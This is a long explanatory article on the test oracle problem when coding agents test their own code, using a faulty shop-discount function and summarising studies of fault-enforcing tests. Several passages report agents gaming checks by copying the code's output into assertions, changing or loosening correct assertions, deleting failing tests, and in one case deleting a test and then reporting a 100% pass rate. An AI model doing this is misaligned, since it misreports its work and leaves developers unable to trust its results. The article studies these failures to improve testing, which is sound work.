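# The test oracle problem when coding agents test their own code

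## What a passing test does and does not show

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and checking whether the outputs are right. A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Researchers have written about the problem since the late 1970s, mostly with human programmers in mind.

Coding agents are programs built around a large language model that can read a code base, edit files and run commands. One agent often writes both a piece of software and its tests. Agents can produce test inputs easily, but expected outputs are harder. An agent that misunderstands what the software should do can repeat that mistake in the tests, which then pass even though the software is wrong.

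### Tests, assertions and the agent's loop

The basic automated test is the unit test, a few lines of code that call one small part of a program, typically a single function, with a fixed input. *Oracle Testing* (2020), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example `assert mult(2,3) == 6`, which calls the function `mult` on 2 and 3 and compares the result with 6. The comparison is the assertion, a statement about the program that is either true or false when the test runs. If it is false, the test fails and the testing tool reports the mismatch. All the tests for a program make up its test suite, which programmers call "green" when every test passes.

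Nobody would dispute the 6. Now suppose a web shop has a requirement that orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off, and an agent writes the following function.

```python
def price(amount):
    if amount > 100:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

The function gives the discount only above 100 because it uses `>` where the requirement calls for `>=`. So `price(50)` and `price(150)` correctly return 50 and 135, but `price(100)` returns 100 instead of 90. Here 90 is the intended behaviour, which is what the requirement specifies or the user wants, and 100 is the observed behaviour, which is what the program does when run, whether right or wrong.

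Simon Fraser University's course notes *Testing Terminology* distinguish a fault, a flaw in the code, from a failure, a deviation from required behaviour that someone observes when the program runs. Here the fault is one missing character, and it causes a failure at exactly one order value. Faults like this can stay in delivered software for a long time because no test has triggered the failure.

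Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe how a coding agent works through a task of this sort. The agent breaks the task down, changes the code, writes and runs tests, and fixes what failed, repeating until every check it can see passes. Then it reports that the change is ready. In each round, the model receives the test results as text, such as "expected 90, got 100" for a failing test, and uses them to make the next edit.

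Such a failure message shows that the code and the test disagree, but not which is wrong. The agent can replace `>` with `>=` in the function or 90 with 100 in the test, and either edit makes the test pass. Human developers normally investigate whether the fault lies in the code or the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) contrasts this with test generators built on language models, which treat the code as correct and repair or discard the test. A coding agent can edit both files, and its loop ends once the test passes, whichever file it changed.

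### The oracle problem

The term "test oracle" goes back to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). Under Howden's fuller definition from 1981, which appears in a post by Michael Bolton on the testing blog DevelopSense, testing requires an external mechanism against which someone can check the output. Howden's examples include tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results, and informal descriptions of the design or requirements. For agents, the important word is "external", because if the expected value comes from the program under test, the test compares the program with itself and can hardly fail.

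In the early 1980s, Elaine Weyuker described programs for which no test oracle is available as non-testable. Some of these are programs that people write to find an answer nobody knows yet. She also observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton's example is a cosine function that returns 4.2, which must be wrong because cosines lie between -1 and 1. In the shop example, a price of 110 euros for a 100-euro order would also be clearly wrong, since a discount cannot raise a bill. But a price of 100 euros is plausible, and only someone who knows where the discount starts can tell whether it is wrong.

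The standard reference on the subject is a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, which makes the idea exact. An oracle D is a function that takes a record of what went into the program and what came back, and returns true or false. It is a partial function, so for some records it gives no verdict at all. The assertion `price(150) == 135` gives a verdict on one order value and none on any other. Beside D the survey sets an idealised oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody can know except in trivial cases. Two properties then follow:

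- D is sound if everything it accepts really is correct: D(a) ⇒ G(a).
- D is complete if it accepts everything that is correct: G(a) ⇒ D(a).

Suppose the correct price of a 100-euro order is 90, and a test checks only that the price does not exceed 100. That oracle is complete because it accepts the correct 90, but unsound because it also accepts an incorrect 100. An assertion that the price equals 100 is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the incorrect price and rejects the correct one. An expected result that rejects correct code is a false oracle. Barr and colleagues add that no oracle can in general be both sound and complete, so testing in practice relies on partial oracles.

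Bolton goes further and objects to the emphasis on correctness. He argues that output is only ever correct relative to some model or principle, which may itself be out of date or mistaken. He prefers to define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem during testing. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* similarly treats oracles as useful aids to a decision that sometimes point to the wrong one. The dispute matters less for the shop example, where a plain sentence sets the answer at 100 euros, than for the meaning of "passed". On either view, a passing test shows only that the output agreed with something fallible.

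Barr and colleagues observe in their 2015 survey that researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, while automating oracles had received much less attention and remained less well solved. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey collected, 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle exists, which is the situation most working testers face. Foundational work on testing theory had also largely overlooked oracles, so *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) added them to an earlier formal account of testing.

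According to the survey, Alan Turing was the first to see a need to separate the tester from the developer. He suggested that the two communicate through assertions, which the developer writes and the tester checks. A coding agent that does both jobs removes that separation.

### Where an expected result can come from

Barr and colleagues classify oracles by origin as specified, derived, implicit or human. The discount example is a useful way to try out each kind, because the only open question is what an order of exactly 100 euros should cost.

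A specified oracle comes from a formal specification, a description of the program in mathematical or similarly strict notation. For the shop, the rule would be that the result is 0.9 times the amount if the amount is at least 100, and the amount itself otherwise. A tool can evaluate that rule on thousands of orders without help. Some languages let programmers attach such rules to the code as contracts, conditions that must hold before and after a function runs.

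Usually no formal specification exists to serve as a test oracle. When one does exist, it can be imprecise, and its rules can be hard to match to concrete outputs. For example, a 10% discount on an order of 109.99 euros gives 98.991 euros, an amount that can't be charged. Whether the customer should pay 98.99 or 99.00 depends on a rounding policy that the discount rule leaves out.

A derived oracle comes from some other artefact connected with the program, and the usual one is an older version. Regression testing, which means rerunning tests after a change to see whether things that worked before still work, rests on the assumption that the previous version was right about them. An expected result taken from what the existing code does is a regression oracle. Suppose the shop had no discount until this week. The old version returned 50 for an order of 50, and that answer still holds. It also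 returned 100 for 100 and 150 for 150, and the new requirement has made both wrong. Barr and colleagues write the general rule for changed requirements as a split:

D_new(a) = ΔD(a) where the changed requirement applies, and D_old(a) everywhere else.

So somebody has to know where the change begins to apply, and the start of the discount is exactly what the agent got wrong.

Other derived oracles don't need an older version of the program. Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second program that does the same job but is written by a different team or in a different programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates every difference in their outputs. The method depends on the second program being independent, because it can't reveal a mistake that both programs share, such as starting the discount above 100.

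Metamorphic testing, another derived approach, checks relations that must hold between several runs of one program. The survey's example is the exponential function. Since e^a times e^-a equals 1, a program p that computes the function should give p(0.3) × p(-0.3) = 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either value. In the shop, doubling an order that already qualifies for the discount should double its price. The faulty function returns 100 for an order of 100 and 180 for an order of 200. Since 180 is not twice 100, the tester can see there is a fault without knowing that the first price should be 90. But the tester must know that an order of 100 qualifies. A tester who shared the agent's misreading would start doubling at 101 and miss the fault.

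A tool can also derive an oracle from the program's own runs. Daikon, which Barr and colleagues describe, runs a program on many inputs and proposes the properties that held every time as likely rules. Given the faulty function, such a tool could easily propose "orders up to 100 pay full price". People can filter the proposals, but the survey cites an experiment on Java programs in which participants misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

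The survey also counts ordinary written text, including requirements documents, as a derived source, because such text is often partial and ambiguous and no tool can evaluate it directly. Developers are much more likely to write it than a formal specification. Agents depend heavily on this source, since their task descriptions are usually a few sentences of plain language. Even a phrase as clear as "orders of 100 euros or more" leaves open whether the 100 includes delivery.

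Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the particular program. A crash is nearly always an error, and so is a memory leak or a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. Fuzzing uses an implicit oracle: it feeds a program large amounts of random input and watches for crashes. It finds many security holes, but it would never find the discount fault, because `price(100)` returns a plausible number without crashing or hanging.

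When no artefact can supply the expected result, a person has to judge whether the output is correct. Barr and colleagues focus mainly on the effort this takes, both in writing expected results and in evaluating outputs. The shop's owner knows at once that 100 euros should become 90 but needs a calculator for 137.46. The survey reports that people judged test results faster and more accurately when the test strings resembled real language. It also describes an attempt to use anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, as judges. This was feasible, but the workers needed enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. In the shop example, someone who has not seen the requirement cannot tell where the discount should start.

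It is much easier for a coding agent to run the new function and copy its output into the assertion than to use any of these methods. This produces a regression oracle from code that nobody has checked yet, so the copied value is correct only when the code is. Charoosaei and colleagues note that language models are prone to copy output this way when the code is their main description of what the program should do.

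### Four kinds of test

Whether a copied or misread expectation does damage depends on the test's input. Charoosaei and colleagues sort tests by running each one on both the faulty code and a reference version that they take as correct. In the shop example, the reference version is the same function with `>=`.

| Test | Faulty code | Reference version | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price(100) == 90` | fails (returns 100) | passes (returns 90) | fault-revealing |
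| `price(100) == 100` | passes (returns 100) | fails (returns 90) | fault-enforcing |
| `price(150) == 135` | passes (returns 135) | passes (returns 135) | weak |
| `price(100) == 110` | fails (returns 100) | fails (returns 90) | invalid |

A test that compares against one exact value has exactly four possible outcomes. Let e be the expected value, c the value from the current code, and r the value from the reference version. The test is fault-revealing when e = r and c differs from both, fault-enforcing when e = c and r differs from both, weak when all three agree, and invalid when e matches neither c nor r. So a test can miss a fault because its input never reaches the fault, as with 150, or because its expected value is wrong, as with the 100 in the second row.

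A test can also be weak because its assertion is too loose. `price(100) > 0` uses the input that triggers the bug, but it passes on both the correct and the buggy version because almost any price satisfies it. A test can be invalid without containing a wrong number. For example, a test that relies on a missing file also fails on both versions.

A test is weak only relative to a particular fault. If a later edit accidentally raised the discount to 20%, `price(150)` would return 120, and the test in the third row would catch it. It therefore makes little sense to delete a test just because it is weak against one fault.

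The classification requires two versions of the code, but in the middle of a task there is only one. The agent and the developer who receives its work can see only the results on the current code, where `price(100) == 100` and `price(150) == 135` pass and the tests with expected values 90 and 110 fail. A loop that stops when every test passes, with the fault still in place, therefore keeps only the fault-enforcing test and the weak one. Charoosaei and colleagues make the same point about test generators that accept a test only if it passes on the current code. They note that if the code is faulty, an accepted test can only be weak or fault-enforcing.

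The argument applies only if the fault is still in place. If the agent writes the assertion with 90, sees it fail, and corrects the function, the test has exposed the fault and will keep checking for the right behaviour. The agent might instead change the 90 to 100, drop the test, or never write the 90 at all. In each of these cases the suite passes while the function is still faulty, so none of its tests, however many there are, can reveal the fault.

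Bolton quotes Edsger Dijkstra's warning that tests can show the presence of errors but never their absence. (Howden's 1978 paper studied special situations in which testing can amount to a proof, but ordinary programs seldom meet those conditions.) People usually apply the warning to untested inputs, but it also applies to tested inputs when the expected value is wrong. The suite containing `price(100) == 100` tests the one order value on which the function fails, and the test passes.

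Sion and April describe the programs that pass a given suite as a much larger set than the programs that satisfy the specification, because the suite samples only a small part of the possible inputs. In the shop example, these programs can be counted. Suppose the discount is 10%, amounts are whole euros, and the only open question is the smallest order that qualifies. The tests `price(50) == 50` and `price(150) == 135` both pass for any minimum from 51 to 150, so a hundred different programs pass, and only one of them is right. Adding `price(100) == 90` leaves the fifty with a minimum of 100 or less, and adding `price(99) == 99` as well leaves only the right one. Adding `price(100) == 100` to the first two tests instead leaves the fifty with a minimum of 101 or more, all of which are wrong.

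## Why tests written after the code repeat its mistakes

If every test in a suite passes while the shop's `price` function is still faulty, none of those tests reveals the fault. An agent that has just written `if amount > 100` can end up asserting the wrong value, `price(100) == 100`, in four ways. The finished test looks the same in each case, but a measure that prevents one way of making the mistake may not prevent another.

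### Four routes into the assertion

The agent can get a test's expected value from the code. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and everything already in the conversation influences each choice, including the function if the agent has already written it. To complete `price(100) ==`, the model only has to follow the code: 100 is not greater than 100, so the condition is false and the function returns the amount, 100. That value accurately describes what the code does. The requirement is probably in the conversation too, but the answer is easier to get from the code.

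Running the function is even easier. The agent calls `price(100)`, gets 100 and pastes it into the assertion. A model that works out the result by reading the code sometimes makes a mistake, and the resulting test failure can prompt someone to look again. Pasted output matches what the code does, so the test passes even if the code is wrong. Some older tools work this way on purpose. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) describes EvoSuite, a Java test generator that takes its expected results from the current program and assumes they are right. These results are regression oracles, which can't check whether newly written code is correct.

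Even when an agent writes the correct expected value in a test, it may change or delete the test when the code fails it. Suppose the agent correctly writes `price(100) == 90`, but the code returns 100. An agent that assumes the code is right will try to fix the test by changing the 90 to 100, loosening the assertion to `price(100) > 0`, or deleting the test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of agents that repair tests, documents both loosening and deletion. In its example of loosening, a check that a value equals 5 becomes a check that accepts any non-zero value. In one suite, the agent tried several times to repair a navigation test, then deleted it and reported a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

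All of this assumes that the agent understood the requirement. If it took "orders of 100 euros or more" to mean orders above 100, it would write `>` in the function and 100 as the expected result in the test, and the misreading would cause both mistakes independently. Writing the test first would not help, because the test would still expect 100 and the agent would write the code to match. Having a separate writer produce the test without seeing the code would help only if that writer read the requirement differently.

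Such shared mistakes are hard to count. *TDD-Agent* (2026) presents an agent that refines code and tests together. In most of its failed tasks, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the repository's held-out tests. In less than 10% of the failures, the agent corrected the wrong side, changing good code to suit a bad test or dropping a good test to suit bad code. But code and tests can agree without sharing a misreading, because the tests may not have used inputs that reached the fault.

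Reading is easier to study, since an experimenter can take the code out of the model's view and see what changes.

### Correct assertions beside faulty code

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis first gave a model a simpler task than writing tests. They showed it a Java method, a test with its assertion missing, and a candidate assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. They showed each correct assertion twice, once with the original method and once with a version containing a seeded fault. The right answer is "correct" both times, because a fault in the code does not change what the method is supposed to do. In the shop example, this would mean asking about `price(100) == 90` once with the function using `>=` and once with it using `>`.

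The code came from 24 open-source repositories. The four original models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Codestral, all of which newer models have since replaced. The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. These are the shares of correct assertions that each model recognised when it could see the whole class around the method:

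| Model | Beside correct code | Beside faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

GPT-5-mini outperformed the other models when shown correct code, but its performance also fell the most, by 27 percentage points, when the code was faulty. The researchers asked for reasons in some cases, and one model said it had rejected a correct assertion because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the implementation.

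The researchers also tried telling GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy and, separately, asking it to summarise the method before judging. Both changed the accuracy slightly, but the model still based its judgments on the implementation. Meaningful names did help, presumably because a name like `shouldFail` carries some of the developer's intention. Accuracy fell by up to 15.4 points when they replaced test and variable names with `test0`, `var0` and so on.

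Judging an assertion is a different task from writing one. The researchers also asked the models to write assertions, but showed them only correct code for that part, so the experiment did not test how faulty code affects the assertions they write.

### Tests written after the code and tests written without it

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, July 2026) filled that gap by using faults that models had made themselves. The study took Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval+ (164 short problems), MBPP (974 beginners' exercises) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use external libraries). Each task comes with a description, a reference solution and a set of tests. The five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

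To collect faulty programs, the researchers had each model write ten solutions per task, at a setting that encourages variety. They kept programs that ran without crashing but returned at least one wrong output. They then removed any that failed more than half of the reference tests, because they considered those faults too easy to find. If several programs for a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The shop's `price` function would be a strong candidate, since it is wrong at only one order value.

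In one condition, the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, and the model was then asked to write unit tests. In the other, the same model wrote tests in a fresh session from only the task description. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. The independent tests detected more faults with all five models, and each difference was statistically significant.

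In other runs, all in fresh sessions, adding the faulty program to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description as well, so that the model saw only code, lowered it by another 1.9 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. So the model made almost no use of the description when it also had the code. By contrast, according to the 2026 study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2024) found that including a task description with the faulty code improves detection.

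The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason about the expected behaviour before writing tests. The table shows how many points of detection each model lost compared with tests written from the description alone.

| Model | Code added to the description | Code and chain-of-thought | Code earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
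| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 9.5 | 7.9 |

Chain-of-thought made essentially no difference. The paper reports an average loss of 13.4 points with it and 13.2 without it. (The five chain-of-thought figures in the table average 14.4, and the conversation figures average 12.7 rather than the reported 11.7, so the paper probably contains a misprint or two.) Two other techniques did no better. The loss was 15.5 points when the model summarised the code first, and 13.4 when it drafted tests and then answered questions to check them.

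The independent tests detected more faults even though they were neither more numerous nor more thorough. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone, compared with 7,789 when it had to check its own draft. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, was above 95% in most conditions whether or not the model had seen the code. The researchers also counted how often a test made the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently, regardless of whether its assertion was correct. Tests from the description alone often did worst on this measure. Tests written with the code in view triggered the fault at least as often but had wrong expected values, as would happen if the models took those values from the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis offer this only as a likely explanation because they did not check the expected values directly.

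On MBPP, tests written only from three deliberately weakened versions of each task description still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code together.

The tasks are small, though, and the models are mostly the cheaper ones in their makers' ranges. The experiment also leaves out two of the routes, because models could revise a test only if it failed to compile. They could not paste in observed output or "repair" a correct assertion that the faulty code failed. An agent with a terminal can do both, and its detection rate could well be lower than 14%. Even when the models could not see the code, their tests missed three quarters of these faults, because the models misread the task or chose inputs that didn't trigger the fault. A later section covers who should write the tests and what they should see.

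### Real bugs in Java projects

Short exercises might exaggerate or hide the effect. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects with the code before and after each fix. The methods cover 233 bugs in 17 projects. Two of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which makes 13 settings. Each model wrote tests once from the buggy version and once from the fixed one, and the researchers ran every test on both versions.

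Running the tests on both versions corrects a flaw in how Huang and colleagues measured the effect. They counted every test that passes on the buggy code as a sign that the code had misled the model, which would include `price(150) == 135`, a correct test. Zhao and colleagues found that 93.8% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed code, so those tests were only weak. The new metric counts only the remaining 6.2%, which were fault-enforcing.

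| Models | Code in the prompt | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 settings | buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| All 13 settings | fixed | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Without reasoning | buggy | 2.94% | 3.51% |
| Without reasoning | fixed | 0.44% | 7.96% |
| With reasoning | buggy | 4.61% | 2.54% |
| With reasoning | fixed | 0.47% | 8.99% |

The percentages are shares of all the tests a model wrote. Buggy code multiplied the fault-enforcing share by about eight and cut the fault-revealing share by almost two thirds. The "fixed" rows show how well the same models test when the code doesn't mislead them. A developer couldn't recreate that condition, because nobody has the fixed version while the bug is undiscovered.

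The percentages are small, but many methods were affected. When given buggy code, the average model wrote at least one fault-revealing test for 45 of the 318 methods (14%) and at least one fault-enforcing test for 62. The 14% happens to match the rate from the Python exercises, although the two studies chose their faults quite differently.

One of the bugs was in a method that compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to the same three letters in a different kind of text object, but the buggy version treats them as different. A model given that version wrote a test asserting that they differ.

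Reasoning made the tests worse when the code was buggy. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 149 fault-enforcing tests without reasoning and 187 with it, and 88 fault-revealing tests either way. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning raised the number of fault-enforcing tests from 114 to 155 and lowered the number of fault-revealing ones from 140 to 99. Across the 13 settings, models that wrote more fault-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write more fault-enforcing tests from buggy code (a correlation of 0.90 for the counts and 0.72 for the shares). Zhao and colleagues infer that the models best at producing correct tests are also the most easily misled by buggy code, which would fit GPT-5-mini's large drop in the earlier experiment. Still, 13 settings are few, and all 11 models date from 2025 or before.

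The researchers also looked for the effect in the probabilities that models assign to text. They scored a test T, given some code C, by the average log-probability of its tokens:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) · Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A higher score (closer to zero) means the model is more likely to write that test. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, fault-enforcing tests averaged -1.21 beside buggy code and -1.31 beside fixed code. Fault-revealing tests shifted the other way, averaging -1.30 beside buggy code and -1.23 beside fixed code. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 0.10 makes each token about 10% more likely on average, and this compounds over a whole test. Two other open models showed the same shifts. To avoid bias toward a model's own style, the researchers never used a model to score tests written by a model from the same developer.

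Zhao and colleagues told the models to analyse the code for mistakes and then write tests as though someone had fixed them, with the buggy code still in view. The fault-enforcing share was 3.85% and the fault-revealing share was 3.06%, both almost unchanged. The warning given to GPT-4o-mini also failed to help. Replacing the code with a written specification did help, as the next section discusses.

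### Generators that discard failing tests

Many test generators run each new test and treat a failure as a fault in the test, so their design assumes that the code is right. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) examines two of them. CoverAgent discards every test that doesn't pass on the current code, keeps only those that raise coverage, and instructs the model not to write more tests like the failures. When a test fails, CoverUp sends the failure message to the model and asks it to repair the test. For comparison, the paper also examines GitHub Copilot, which at the time wrote tests without running them.

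All three wrote tests for 287 faulty programs by students in an introductory Python course, and the researchers ran the tests on each faulty program and on a reference solution.

| Tool | Suites that pass on both programs | Suites that pass only on the faulty program | Rejected tests that were fault-revealing | Rejected tests that were invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverAgent | 116 | 171 | 470 | 1,296 |
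| CoverUp | 29 | 62 | 400 | 235 |

CoverAgent produced a suite for every program, and 60% of those suites would reject the correct solution. So would 68% of CoverUp's suites, and for another 196 programs CoverUp's repairs failed and it delivered nothing. Copilot's unfiltered suites caught the fault in 194 of the 287 programs, and only 12 of them enforced it. This comparison is a little unfair to the filtering tools, because a single fault-enforcing test makes the whole suite count as bad. The rejected tests are counted individually, so they don't have this problem. CoverUp rejected 635 tests, and 63% of them revealed a fault, so most of the tests it discarded were ones a tester would want.

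Filtering is useful, as CoverAgent's 1,296 invalid tests show, because models write many tests that are wrong on any version of the code. CoverAgent's design follows TestGen-LLM, an internal tool at Meta. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review of research on coding agents, reports that 75% of TestGen-LLM's tests for Instagram built correctly and 57% passed reliably. Some of the tests that built but didn't pass may have found a bug, but a filter that checks only whether tests pass would discard them too.

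Mathews and Nagappan also tried the two tools on a real bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. For more than three years, SymPy had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. Both tools discarded their tests that encoded a 1. In the shop example, the equivalent would be a suite with tests at 50 and 150 but none at 100.

Their experiment used GPT-4o and the 2024 version of Copilot, but the Defects4J study shows the same tendency with later models. When Zhao and colleagues sent error messages back to the model for three rounds of revision, the buggy-code condition gained an average of 32 fault-enforcing tests and 18 fault-revealing ones. It had 138 and 104 before the revisions, so the proportion of fault-enforcing tests rose.

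High coverage doesn't show whether tests repeat the code's mistakes. In a companion study of more than 100,000 generated tests, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found that coverage is a useful guide to bug detection when the code in the prompt is correct, but is unreliable when that code may contain the bug.

### What a passing suite is worth

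All this makes it possible to estimate how much a developer should conclude from "all tests pass". Suppose that 20% of an agent's programs are faulty and that correct programs always pass. Out of 1,000 programs, 200 are faulty. Tests that detect 14% of the faults stop 28 of them, so 972 programs pass and 172 of those are faulty, or 17.7%. Tests that detect 25% stop 50, which leaves 150 faulty programs among 950, or 15.8%. So a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 17.7% with tests written after the code, and to 15.8% with independent ones. In general, if p is the chance of a fault beforehand and d the detection rate, then

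P(fault | pass) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Both detection rates are for faults chosen to be hard to detect. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis excluded crashes and obvious errors and then picked the program that failed the fewest tests. An ordinary mix of faults would give higher rates, and a pass would then be stronger evidence that the code is correct. Copilot's 68% on the students' programs shows how much the choice of faults matters. The 20% starting chance of a fault is only an illustration. If it were 50%, a pass would lower it to 46.2% or 42.9%, depending on the detection rate. For a pass to lower the chance from 20% to 5%, a suite would have to detect 79% of the faults.

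Newer models don't reach that, even when they write tests without seeing faulty code. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents with six recent frontier models write test suites from specifications, then ran the suites against applications with an average of 74 seeded faults, each violating one requirement. The best agent's suites caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents stayed below 40%. At 55%, a pass would lower the 20% to 10.1%. The agents had mostly understood the specifications, since 88% of their tests were valid on the reference implementation and their own implementations passed up to 93% of the reference tests. Because the faults were seeded rather than the agents' own mistakes, the study doesn't repeat the comparison with and without the code.

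The calculation also made the generous assumption that correct programs always pass. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four current models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human-written implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request. If s is the share of correct programs that pass, the last term of the formula, 1 − p, becomes (1 − p)s. The final column applies this to the 20% example.

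| Model | Suites that pass the correct human code | Suites that fail wrong code | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 29.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, code that passes the model's suite is more likely to be faulty than code that hasn't been tested, because their suites accepted wrong code more often than the correct human code. This could happen if the same misreading shaped both the suite and the wrong program, or if the suites required details the specification left open. The figures are rough, because only repositories where the model had written a wrong implementation could show whether its suites catch one, and there were 7 of these for Fable 5 and 10 for GPT-5.6. The last column also presumably overstates the danger in an ordinary session,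 since a model's own correct program should pass its suite more often than someone else's correct program does.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program stage by stage, compares the results of agents' own tests with those of hidden tests. Its agents ran models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. Across runs matched by task and stage, the pass rate on the hidden tests for the new feature was 52.9% when the run ended with the agent's own tests passing and 47.9% when it ended with them failing.

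## Deriving the expected result from the requirement

The shop's requirement is "orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off", so a 100-euro order should cost 90 euros. An agent that has already read the function is less likely to derive that price, because Konstantinou and colleagues found that a model given both the code and its description hardly uses the description. It is safer to work out the expected results before reading the code.

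### From sentences to assertions

Deriving the expected result starts with collecting every statement of what the program should do. Suppose the shop has four: the requirement, a line on the help page that lists shipping at 5 euros, the signature `price(amount)`, which shows that the function takes a single number, and the everyday rule that prices have at most two decimals. If the change began as a bug report, the report should be included too.

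Comments in the code can also help establish the expected result, because they sometimes record an intention that the code fails to carry out. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library for processing HTML. A comment describes a "deep copy" of an object, meaning that later changes to the original should not affect the copy. But the code let the two objects share some of their data, so a test that changes the original and expects the copy to stay the same fails. The word "deep" in the comment is the reason to trust the test's expected result over the code's behavior.

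Next, each statement becomes a concrete input and a result, which the agent or developer works out without running the function.

| Statement | Input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| "orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off" | order of 100 | 90 |
| the same sentence | order of 150 | 135 |
| implied by the same sentence | order of 99 | 99 |
| "10% off", prices have two decimals | order of 109.99 | open: 98.99 or 99.00 |
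| "orders of 100 euros", shipping costs 5 euros | goods for 95, shipping 5 | open: 100, 90 or 90.50 |

The last row concerns whether the 100 euros are measured before or after shipping. Suppose a customer orders goods for 95 euros and shipping adds 5. If the threshold applies before shipping, the order doesn't qualify and the customer pays 100. If it applies after shipping, the order comes to exactly 100 and qualifies, so the customer pays 90 if the discount covers shipping or 90.50 if it covers only the goods. The signature doesn't settle this, since `amount` could be either figure. All the readings give the same result for an order that the customer collects from the shop without shipping, so the test at 100 euros can use that order, and the shop's owner can decide the rest.

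The price of a 99-euro order is an inference, though hardly anyone would dispute it. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, calls a requirement explicit if the auditing agent can quote a clause of the task that states it, and implicit otherwise. If most models skip an implicit requirement, the method treats this as a flaw in the task description and doesn't count the omission against a solution. The paper concedes that some of these requirements may be clear ones that models often overlook. Asking whoever wrote the requirement is a better option for a developer than counting models.

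Finally, every assertion gets a note of the sentence behind it.

```python
def test_discount_starts_at_100():
    # "orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off" (no shipping)
    assert price(100) == 90

def test_smaller_order_pays_full_price():
    # implied by the same sentence
    assert price(99) == 99

# OPEN: does shipping count towards the 100 euros?
# Goods 95 + shipping 5 could cost 100, 90 or 90.50.
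# No assertion until the shop decides.
```

The note makes copied values easy to spot. No sentence in the collection supports `price(100) == 100`, so an agent required to cite one must either leave the test out or misquote the requirement. A reviewer can catch a misquotation by reading the requirement.

*Hallucination to Consensus* (2025) automates part of this for Java. Its pipeline generates tests with tentative expected values from the source code. One agent then extracts requirements from the method's description, and others check each expected value against those requirements and correct it if necessary. If the text is too ambiguous to formalise, the pipeline leaves the formal specification empty and relies on the plain-language requirements.

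### What written rules add

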